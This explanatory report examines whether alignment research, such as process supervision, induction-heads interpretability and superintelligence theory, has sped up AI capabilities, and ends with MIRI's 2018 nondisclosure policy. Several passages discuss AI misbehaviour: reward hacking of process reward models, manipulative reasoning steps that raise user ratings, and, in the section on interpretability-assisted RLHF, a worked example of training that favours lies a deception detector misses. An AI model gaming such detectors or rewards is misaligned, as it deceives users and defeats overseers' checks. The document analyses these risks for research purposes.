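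A company that cared only about correct answers had little reason to switch to process supervision, because the outcome-based method did nearly as well and needed one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. The difference in faulty steps matters more for safety, though the estimates are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to spot a mistake and rises to 31.7% if only one did. Uesato and colleagues also warned that mathematics is an easy case, because bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. By contrast, an AI that manipulates its users may well get better ratings for it.

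### OpenAI's labels and the negative alignment tax

OpenAI found a much clearer advantage for process supervision in May 2023, with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 and MATH, a set of difficult problems. Paid labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The team mainly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. In a later test on small models, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

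The reward model estimates the probability p that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the ratings of five steps at 98% each gives a score of 0.90. If one of the five falls to 20%, the score drops to 0.18, so a single doubtful step can give a whole solution a low score.

The main test was large-scale best-of-n sampling. The GPT-4 model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model was used to select the highest-scoring one. The selected answer was correct 78.2% of the time with the process-supervised model and 72.4% with the outcome-supervised one. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. Because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, the team ran a fairer comparison using smaller reward models, with labels from the large process-supervised model instead of humans. Process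 supervision performed better at every amount of data. The gap was small when there were few labels, which may be why DeepMind had found little difference between the two methods.

Lightman and colleagues attribute process supervision's advantage to its more precise feedback. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so a label that only marks a solution as wrong gives a reward model little information. The researchers deliberately did not take the natural next step of training GPT-4 itself against the reward model.

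OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, along with the labelling instructions, but kept the GPT-4 models private. Lightman and colleagues hoped the data would remove a barrier to alignment research elsewhere, and few small groups could have paid for that many labels.

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the tax for process supervision as negative, "at least in the math domain", because the safer method also solved more problems. OpenAI hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt process supervision. A commenter on a LessWrong repost objected that the experiments were about capabilities and supported the safety claim only by analogy.

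The objection is fair. OpenAI graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so its main result doesn't show whether their reasoning was sounder, which DeepMind had tried to measure. The comparison also left out the cost of the labels. A program can check a final answer for almost nothing, while process supervision required people to read tens of thousands of solutions.

### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

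The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with the weights and an unusually full account of the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from final results alone. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program checked the answers or ran the code against test cases. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, a solution earned 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. Training then used each solution's standing within its group:

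advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every step of a correct solution more likely, including any bad ones. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

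DeepSeek's researchers knew the DeepMind and OpenAI papers. They had tried process reward models during development and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was right, since automatic labels could be poor and human labelling would not scale. They also ran into reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to correct them would have taken more computing power. They thought process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, which was the use OpenAI had tested, so the two companies' findings are compatible.

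Ought and DeepSeek also had different aims. Ought wanted AI to reason in ways that people could follow and endorse, while DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 they added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. If readable reasoning counts as a safety benefit, this loss was a small alignment tax of the ordinary, positive kind.

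Much less is known about OpenAI's o-series, which began with o1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the implementation details of leading reasoning models such as o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 were unknown, with R1 the exception. OpenAI may have used process supervision, PRM800K, both or neither. In any case, as with RLHF, the company did not depend on what it had published.

Other developers could copy DeepSeek's recipe, which needs no step labels. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential". A year after R1's release, *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) said that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relied on outcome rewards.

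### Step rewards without human judgement

Researchers kept working on step rewards, often without human labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces this approach to two projects from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, which generated labels automatically. To score a step, developers stop the solution there, have a model finish it several times and count the successes. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step might score 0.75. Others have since extended step rewards to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate its value from the eventual outcome.

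These methods give detailed feedback but drop most of what Ought cared about. They score a step highly if it tends to lead to a good result, whether or not a person would understand or approve of it. If an agent's goal were high user ratings, a manipulative step that raised them would also score well. Human approval was the expensive part of process supervision, but the safety argument depended on it.

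Some researchers judge steps by criteria other than whether they lead to a correct answer. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses synthetic data and a written rubric to judge steps in several subjects. Under the rubric, a step is good if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate and insightful, and "OK" if it is correct but redundant. *PRO-Step* applies step rewards to models that look up documents, and checks whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved text. Another group takes its labels from formal verification tools, which check reasoning by fixed rules.

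Process reward models still typically fail on mathematics harder than the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, according to findings cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level supervision to the algorithm DeepSeek used, but warns against making a process reward model the main source of reward, because of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese company Tencent, say these models' scores are often noisy, but still want to use process supervision to penalise errors more precisely.

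One part of OpenAI's data that spread widely was the set of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out for testing. It became a common benchmark called MATH-500, which DeepSeek used to evaluate R1. But R1's reasoning training used neither step rewards nor OpenAI's step labels, and many of the researchers who did use step rewards found cheaper labels. Withholding PRM800K would probably have done little to delay reasoning models. It would have been a loss to academics who wanted to study human judgements of reasoning and could not afford to collect them.

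### The 2026 case for speeding up selected capabilities

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, presents a bolder version of Ought's idea of differential capabilities. In it, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider how people might hand over most safety work to AI. They would prefer to use systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be secretly working against their developers. But those systems would need to be good at messy conceptual questions, anticipating safety problems and making strategic decisions with little feedback, so Greenblatt and Stastny want to improve these abilities relative to general capability.

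In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai suggests that AI with better strategic judgement might recognise that using AI to build ever stronger AI is too dangerous, and might help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that this could backfire if the AI is misaligned.

Many alignment researchers accept some risk that their work will advance capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, in which about 70% rejected the view that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. Advancing a capability on purpose goes further than accepting that risk.

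Critics of the proposal argue that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and ordinary AI research. Current models are bad at vague conceptual questions and unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and fixing this would speed up both kinds of research. Faster AI progress would leave less time for work such as campaigning for a pause. Conceptual skill also may not be the main obstacle, because nobody should hand safety research to an AI they can't trust, however good it is at philosophy.

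The critics also point to the history of reasoning models. "Let's think step by step" began as a phrase that people added to prompts, and it helped inspire new training methods. The critics fear that a technique for improving philosophical reasoning would likewise spread to AI research, and that others could reproduce it from even a vague description.

Defenders reply that a small safety group would add little to companies' work on general abilities but could make a real difference in philosophy, which gets less attention. They accept that a new training technique would probably work in other fields, but they think training data has narrower effects. Recordings of philosophers' discussions would mostly make a model better at philosophy, just as teaching it Ainu, a language with very few speakers, would not make it much better at ethical debate in English.

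If the defenders are right, a dataset may be safer to publish than the abstract technique behind it, because researchers can apply the technique in any field. Process supervision is some evidence for this. Researchers extended the idea from mathematics to document search and agents, while OpenAI's labels covered only mathematics. But automatic labels were cheaper than OpenAI's, which may explain much of the difference.

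## How a finding about induction heads shaped new model architectures

RLHF and process supervision are training methods, so it is unsurprising that AI companies tried them on products. A finding in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, only describes how an existing network works, and someone still has to think of a use for it. In March 2022, Anthropic published a study of induction heads, a mechanism that language models use to continue patterns. Nine months later, a team based mainly at Stanford University drew on the study to design an alternative to the transformer, and Nvidia now releases large models that descend from that design.

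### How an induction head continues a pattern

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Transformers make this prediction partly with attention heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then copies in the values of the tokens whose keys match best.

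Induction heads deal with sequences of the form "A B ... A", where they make B a more likely next token. Suppose a model has read "Dr Quill rang the clinic. Later Dr". Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Quill":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token a record of the token before it. The position of "Quill" now contains the information that "Dr" came just before.
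2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the newest "Dr" with those records. The match is at "Quill", so the head copies "Quill" forward and raises its probability.

A single ordinary head can't do this because it scores each pair of tokens using only those two tokens, and "Quill" itself contains no information about what came before it. The two-head mechanism works even if the name never appeared in training, and even on random strings of tokens.

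Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the error on the 500th token with the error on the 50th. In small models, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly one to three billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed. The team also switched off individual attention heads, more than 50,000 times in total, and found that small models lost much of their in-context learning without their induction heads.

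They then altered the architecture to see whether the improvement would move. In their "smeared key" models, each token's key is a blend of its own key and the previous token's, in a proportion s that the model learns:

new key of token j = s × key of token j + (1 − s) × key of token j−1

Smearing the keys gives a single head the information it lacked. A one-layer model with this change showed the abrupt improvement, while an ordinary one-layer model never did.

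The evidence was strongest for small models. For larger ones, with up to 13 billion parameters, the team had mainly correlations, and they called their overall case preliminary. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports that case in somewhat bigger models than the team could test directly. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on an artificial pattern-learning task. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before, but still better than chance.

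### What Anthropic published and what it kept

The paper counts as a full method in this report's terms because it gives the model sizes, the smeared-key formula and step-by-step tests for finding induction heads. In one test, the researcher repeats a string of 25 random tokens four times and measures how much each head attends to the right place in the earlier copies. Anthropic did not release the trained models or the training code.

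Other interpretability researchers managed without these. Anthropic invited several who were already studying induction heads to comment, and published two replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research had found the heads in its own two-layer models. When his team replaced the first head's attention with the fixed rule "look at the previous token", they recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. A simple rule for the induction head itself recovered about 65%.

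Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, applied Olsson and colleagues' definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads in both. The written definition was enough for him to run the test, since other developers had released the models' weights.

### What the designers of H3 took from the paper

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why state-space models were worse than transformers at language. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, the state, and updates it with each token:

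state = A × previous state + B × current token

output = C × state + D × current token

Training sets A, B, C and D. Since the state never grows, the model can't simply keep every token, as a transformer does.

The team looked for the weakness with two small tests. In the induction head test, a special marker appears once in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. The associative recall test requires the same kind of lookup among several pairs. Given "k 7 m 3 p 9 m", for example, the model should answer 3.

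Fu and colleagues justified the tests with Anthropic's argument that this sort of lookup explains most in-context learning. In an appendix, they sketch how two attention layers can solve associative recall, crediting Anthropic's construction as the inspiration. Their design is essentially an induction head, since the first layer attaches the previous token to each token and the second finds the match. The associative recall test itself is older, and Fu and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

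The H3 team borrowed a concept from Anthropic and didn't need its code or weights, or even most of its method. The pattern "A B ... A → B" and the claim that it matters would have been nearly enough.

Existing state-space models did badly on the tests, and the team concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed a layer, H3, to provide both:

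output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V act roughly as query, key and value. The short memory holds the previous token, so in the pair "m 3" from the sequence above, "m" is still available when the model reads "3". Multiplying the two stores "3" in the long memory only if "m" came just before it. The final multiplication outputs "3" only when the current token is "m" again.

H3's short memory shifts the keys by one position, which is very close to what Anthropic's smeared keys do. The H3 team described their layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

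The table below shows their test scores and the perplexity on web text of models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
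| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Not applicable |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, which suggests that the tests had exposed a real weakness. The hybrid results in the last column support the theory less. Gated State Spaces almost completely failed the induction head test, yet with two ordinary attention layers it did nearly as well as the H3 hybrid and better than the transformer. The attention layers apparently supplied most of what had been missing, so the new design mattered much less in a hybrid.

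### Why H3 copes better with long texts

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so for a text of N tokens its work grows with N². H3's work grows with N log N, because its memories apply the same filter all along the text, which a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, can do efficiently. Doubling the text's length quadruples the work for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for H3. For 100,000 tokens, N² is 10 billion, while N log N is about 1.7 million (using base-2 logarithms).

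These figures exaggerate the practical difference, since a model also does a lot of other computation and graphics chips run attention very efficiently. Fu and colleagues had to write special software, FlashConv, to make state-space layers fast on these chips. With 1,536-token prompts, their 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated 1,240 tokens a second, compared with 520 for a similar transformer. The hybrid generates faster mostly because of its fixed-size state, whereas a transformer has to read a store of keys and values that grows with every token.

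They released the code for H3, so anyone who wanted to build on it had both the idea and a working program.

### From Hyena and Mamba to Nvidia's Nemotron models

Hyena, introduced in February 2023 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), generalised H3 to any number of filtering and multiplication steps and dropped the requirement that the filters come from a state-space model. Three of the H3 researchers also worked on Hyena. The Hyena team relied on interpretability more openly than the H3 team had. They made the induction and recall tests harder and used them to choose between designs. They wrote in their acknowledgements that the work would not have been possible without research on how transformers work inside, including Anthropic's. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but this is a stronger statement than a credit in an appendix.

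Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity at 335 million parameters with 20% less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

Gu and Dao (2023) took the more important next step in *Mamba*. They called H3 the basis of the best-known state-space architectures and built their own block by merging H3's block with another standard component. Dao had worked on H3 and Hyena, and Gu had advised on H3's architecture, according to that paper's acknowledgments. Know-how could therefore pass between these projects without anyone writing it down.

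Mamba's main innovation was selection. Earlier state-space models, including H3, updated their state by the same rule for every token. In Mamba, the current token affects the rule, so the model can store a name and ignore a filler word like "um". Gu and Dao used two tasks as motivating examples. One was an induction heads task, and the other required a model to copy certain tokens, spaced at irregular intervals, and ignore the rest. H3 scored 57% on the copying task, but 99.7% when they gave it a selective layer. Mamba also solved the induction task on sequences of a million tokens after training on sequences of 256, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length.

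In language modelling, a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Gu and Dao released the code and the trained models. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H3's FlashConv as a direct precursor of the kind of chip-specific software that Mamba also needed. By this stage, both working code and ideas were contributing to this line of research. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) then introduced Mamba-2, whose core layer is two to eight times faster than Mamba's.

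Nvidia has since built a family of large models using Mamba-2. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes an architecture made mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of their parameters for any one token. It keeps a few attention layers to move information freely between tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the smallest model builds on two earlier Nvidia hybrids. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger model with the same design, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token.

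The newest models came out in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the larger model has 120 billion parameters and scores 51.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In Nvidia's tests, it produced output 2.3 times as fast as Qwen3.5, an open model of similar size. Mamba-2 layers probably explain some of that speed, but Nvidia also compressed the numbers in the network and trained it to draft several tokens at once.

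Nvidia publishes the weights, training recipes and much of the data for its Nemotron models, so others can build on them cheaply. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made by further training Nemotron 3 Super on material that included Welsh legislation and the proceedings of the Welsh parliament.

### Whether the advance lasted

People in AI safety noticed H3 quickly. A forum post from September 2023, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented it as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical, but expressed doubt that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. One commenter, evidently the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, went further. He said that, as far as he knew, none of the capability advances credited to interpretability had turned out to be real, and certainly none had persisted as models grew. He cited the "bitter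 lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power usually beat structure that people build in.

This was a reasonable view when the largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters. It no longer holds for the architecture, since Nvidia's largest hybrid has about 200 times as many parameters. Chan himself listed a few built-in structures that had lasted, such as the shortcut connections between a network's layers, and state-space layers now look like another. Developers of the leading closed models don't say what layers they use, so it is unclear whether those models use the design.

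Anthropic's paper probably caused little of this. State-space models already existed, and their designers had an obvious commercial reason to avoid attention's rising compute requirements. The associative recall test was already six years old. Selection, which made the biggest difference, was Gu and Dao's idea, although an induction task helped to motivate it. Still, three successive teams said that the finding had guided them. I think the paper saved the field some months of searching for the right diagnosis, and that somebody would have found the weakness anyway.

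Withholding the models and code did not prevent this use, because the H3 team did not need them. Only withholding the concept could have made a difference.

### Restricting the audience instead of the detail

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) suggested controlling who reads a finding. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the exact computations inside a network. H3 was part of the reason they wrote the post, and they had confirmed with researchers behind two capability papers that the induction heads work was a core motivation for those papers.

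They arranged the options by the size of the readership:

| Where the finding appears | Who is likely to read it |
|---|---|
| A private document | A small circle whom the researcher trusts |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | The public readership with the highest share of people who care about alignment |
| The preprint site arXiv | Academics, who often ignore blog posts |
| A leading conference | The widest and most mixed readership |

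Findings with high potential to advance capabilities would start in the first row, and low-risk findings could go straight to the last. Hobbhahn and Chan considered fundamental insights about networks risky. They saw less risk in methods that only detect something inside a model, and very little in another example of a known mechanism. They reasoned that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small group working on similar topics, while most readers of a conference paper care more about capabilities.

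They acknowledged that the scheme has drawbacks. Newcomers rarely belong to the trusted circle, academics need publications for their careers, and a private finding gets less criticism. A forum post can also go viral and spread beyond its intended audience.

Several researchers replied within the same post. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction heads paper, thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice of audience. In his view, if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He worried about direct effects like those of induction heads, but thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse a field that needed to grow. He also thought beginners worried far too much.

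Stephen Casper agreed that work too risky to publish is often best avoided. He pointed out that many techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them less capable, which is a reason to publish those techniques. He also thought that mechanistic interpretability might not matter much for either safety or capabilities. He said researchers should ask the same questions about other alignment work, such as RLHF, which was already changing the world.

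Lucius, who gave only a first name, worried much more about the field's future successes than about anything it had already achieved. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements, or at least informal promises of secrecy, before they made a dangerous discovery. Nate Soares favoured the most complete separation: if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with each other, kept them from outsiders and promised not to use them for capabilities. Soares led MIRI, an institute that had already stopped publishing most of its research.

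The induction heads case gives some support to restricting the audience. A private document would have kept the concept from the Stanford team behind H3, while the two replicators, who were already in touch with Anthropic, might well have received it. But the benefit would have been modest if the Stanford team could have found the same weakness with the 2016 test. The restriction would also have hurt others who didn't receive the document, including those who kept testing the theory in later models.

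### Whether understanding helps both sides equally

One argument for this caution is that interpretability can't help alignment much without helping capabilities about as much. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this likely, since a better tool gives better insights to whoever uses it. Lucius thought researchers would need to understand enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training a network. Anyone who could do that would presumably see how to build something better, because developers found today's architectures largely by trial and error.

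A comment under the post described alignment and capabilities as "all one tech tree". The commenter expected the theory of neural networks to be as indivisible as quantum mechanics, which physicists could not have split into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. On this view, the field had produced few capability advances only because its tools were still poor, so its record was no reason to expect that better tools would also produce few.

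The history of H3 supports only half of the commenter's view. It shows that understanding one network can help people design a different one, but in this case they only had to understand a two-step lookup that a student could test for. The commenter had thought that tools far short of reading off a network's whole algorithm were quite safe. H3 suggests that a small insight can matter if it shows engineers what to fix.

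An insight that applies equally well to capabilities and alignment research may still advance one more than the other. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that capabilities research will gain more, because more people work on it and progress there is easier. Another replied that these differences could instead favor alignment, since one more approach may add little where researchers already have many, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem could help a great deal. Both points are sound, so the outcome depends on whether alignment researchers have a concrete use for the insight.

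In 2023 they had few such uses. The main example in that discussion was activation additions, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The first commenter thought this technique came from studying models' values, and recommended such targeted work over general exploration. A defender of exploration answered that it may reveal problems nobody yet knows to target. Researchers found induction heads through exploration, and the finding has so far contributed more to architecture than to any alignment method.

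### Training on what an interpretability tool measures

Developers can also use interpretability in training, without designing a new architecture. Nanda mentioned "interpretability-assisted RLHF", which he expected to improve both capabilities and alignment. Ordinary RLHF scores only the answer. With a tool that measures something inside the network, such as activity associated with deception, a developer could include the reading in the reward:

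reward = raters' score − 3 × deception reading

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering lie scores 5 with raters and has a deception reading of 0.9, for a reward of 2.3. An honest answer scores 4 with a reading of 0.1, for a reward of 3.7, so training would favour honesty, as intended. But if the model could tell the same lie with a reading of 0.1, the reward would be 4.7, and training would favour lies that the tool misses.

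This is the same reward hacking that DeepSeek encountered with process reward models, but here it also makes the measuring tool unreliable. Nanda wanted researchers to practise the technique partly to find out whether it would break their tools and make the remaining failures subtler. Hobbhahn and Chan compared the danger to leaking a test set, because once developers train against a published detector, a good result no longer shows that the model is safe. They recommended keeping some evaluations in reserve.

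One reason to withhold a detector's code, unrelated to slowing capabilities, is that a developer can easily add a finished program to a training run. Turning a general description of the method into a reward would take more work. Outside evaluators also need the finished program, so this is a reason to give it to them but keep it from the people who train the model.

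## How theories of superintelligence attracted AI builders, and why MIRI stopped publishing

Early writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, was more abstract than Anthropic's paper on induction heads, which described a network that existed. It used philosophical prose or theorems about idealised agents to describe machines that nobody knew how to build. This abstraction did not keep the work away from the people who build AI, and its readers and writers helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which specialised in such theory, stopped publishing most of its results.

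### AIXI, a perfect agent that no computer can run

Shane Legg defended his doctoral thesis in Switzerland in June 2008. It explored AIXI, a model of "universal optimal artificial intelligence" devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. As the university's notice, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), explains, AIXI merges Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction with the theory of making decisions in sequence. The agent considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. It discards the programs that contradict its observations so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain:

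weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 89% likely. Turning left gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.89. Turning right gives a reward of 10 if the longer program is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1.11, and AIXI turns right.

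The full version of AIXI weighs infinitely many programs and plans many steps ahead. No computer can carry it out, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. AIXI therefore defines ideal behaviour exactly, but engineers can build almost nothing from it.

### A minute with Peter Thiel

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor who took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, and few did. *Book Review*, by the blogger millicosm, retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded MIRI under an earlier name. Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel.

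Hassabis expected to get about a minute with Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He told the New York Times that he had prepared for a year, according to Business Insider (2023). He talked about chess and how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although they have the same value. Thiel invested in DeepMind, and when Google bought it for about $600 million in January 2014, his venture capital firm held more shares than any of the three founders.

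Theory mattered here because it had brought Legg into a small circle of people who believed in AGI, one of whom knew Thiel, a billionaire. Theory alone did not win Thiel over, since Hassabis opened the conversation with chess, and it did not provide DeepMind's technology. The company's first famous system, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, combined a neural network with Q-learning, a method from 1989. AIXI may have influenced Legg's ambition to build a single agent that could learn any task from rewards, but plenty of reinforcement learning researchers had that ambition without it.

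### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the founders of OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine much smarter than people might pursue goals that conflict with human goals, and that people might get only one chance to set its goals correctly. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and compared the danger of AI with that of nuclear weapons. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December, Musk, Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI.

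Both had taken the book as a warning, and they responded by starting a company to build what it warned about, hoping to do so safely. Guest and colleagues describe this effect, in which talk of AI's dangers leads people to build it.

Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong reached some of the same people. *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (McGill, 2025), drawing on Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that Greg Brockman, another founder, had run a LessWrong reading group at Stripe, his previous company. Thiel warned Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe this stuff".

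On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many AI builders interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone would discuss the idea, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had been publicly accusing Altman's industry of endangering everyone, so the compliment was also a jab, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally. The claim about DeepMind matches other accounts. Altman's word is the best evidence available about the decision to start OpenAI, since he was there and Yudkowsky was not on the staff.

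An essay could more easily attract AI builders when few people took AGI seriously. Altman has said that in 2014 people were "afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI effort (Fortune, 2025). Writers who had made the subject respectable to a few hundred clever readers had, in effect, done some of his recruiting. But the man he most wanted, and sought out at a conference, was Ilya Sutskever, who had made his name with AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in images far better than earlier programs. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing did not explain how to train such a network.

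The theory attracted people and money, but the usable methods came from elsewhere. Withholding code would have changed nothing, because there was no code and the founders were attracted by the theory's conclusion. How much the writing sped up AI is uncertain. Google had its own deep-learning team by 2011 and would have kept spending, so the theory's clearest effect was on who led the field and what they believed. DeepMind and OpenAI also hired safety teams early, and those teams developed RLHF. Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes up for the harm, and has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

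### What MIRI kept private and what it still published

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, defined this as keeping research inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI's move away from publishing coincided with a new line of research. Since 2014 it had worked on what it called agent foundations, mathematical questions about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. It now also had researchers and engineers writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They were looking for a new basis for optimisation that would be easier to understand and aim than gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections. MIRI had no plans to publish the technical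 details of this work.

Much of the older kind of work stayed public. In the same week, MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed new posts on decision theory and *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to agent foundations. MIRI's fundraising post promised a paper on "inner alignment", the problem that a trained system may end up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. That paper came out in 2019 and became one of the field's standard references. In practice, MIRI withheld the research closest to working code and released a good deal of the theory. But most of the reasons Soares gave for the policy concerned ideas, and he did not cite the danger of code.

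### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares said that MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example that the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about why infinity plus eight is still infinity. Students today can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians developed and passed on better concepts.

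Nobody can tell in advance what else a better concept will be good for. Soares illustrated this with two branches of mathematics. In the first, interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations safer but will never make ordinary ones faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

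Probability theory, by contrast, is useful indirectly. Researchers relied on it when they discovered machine learning, but it can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a network that does so while hardly thinking about probability. An insight of this kind might lead to much more capable AI five or ten years later, by a route its discoverers couldn't foresee. Since MIRI didn't know which kind of insight it would find, Soares favoured long delays.

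He gave other reasons for not publishing that would apply even if the research were harmless. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he thought outsiders gained little from them. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Researchers had also caught themselves avoiding lines of thought in case they turned out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a tedious approval process.

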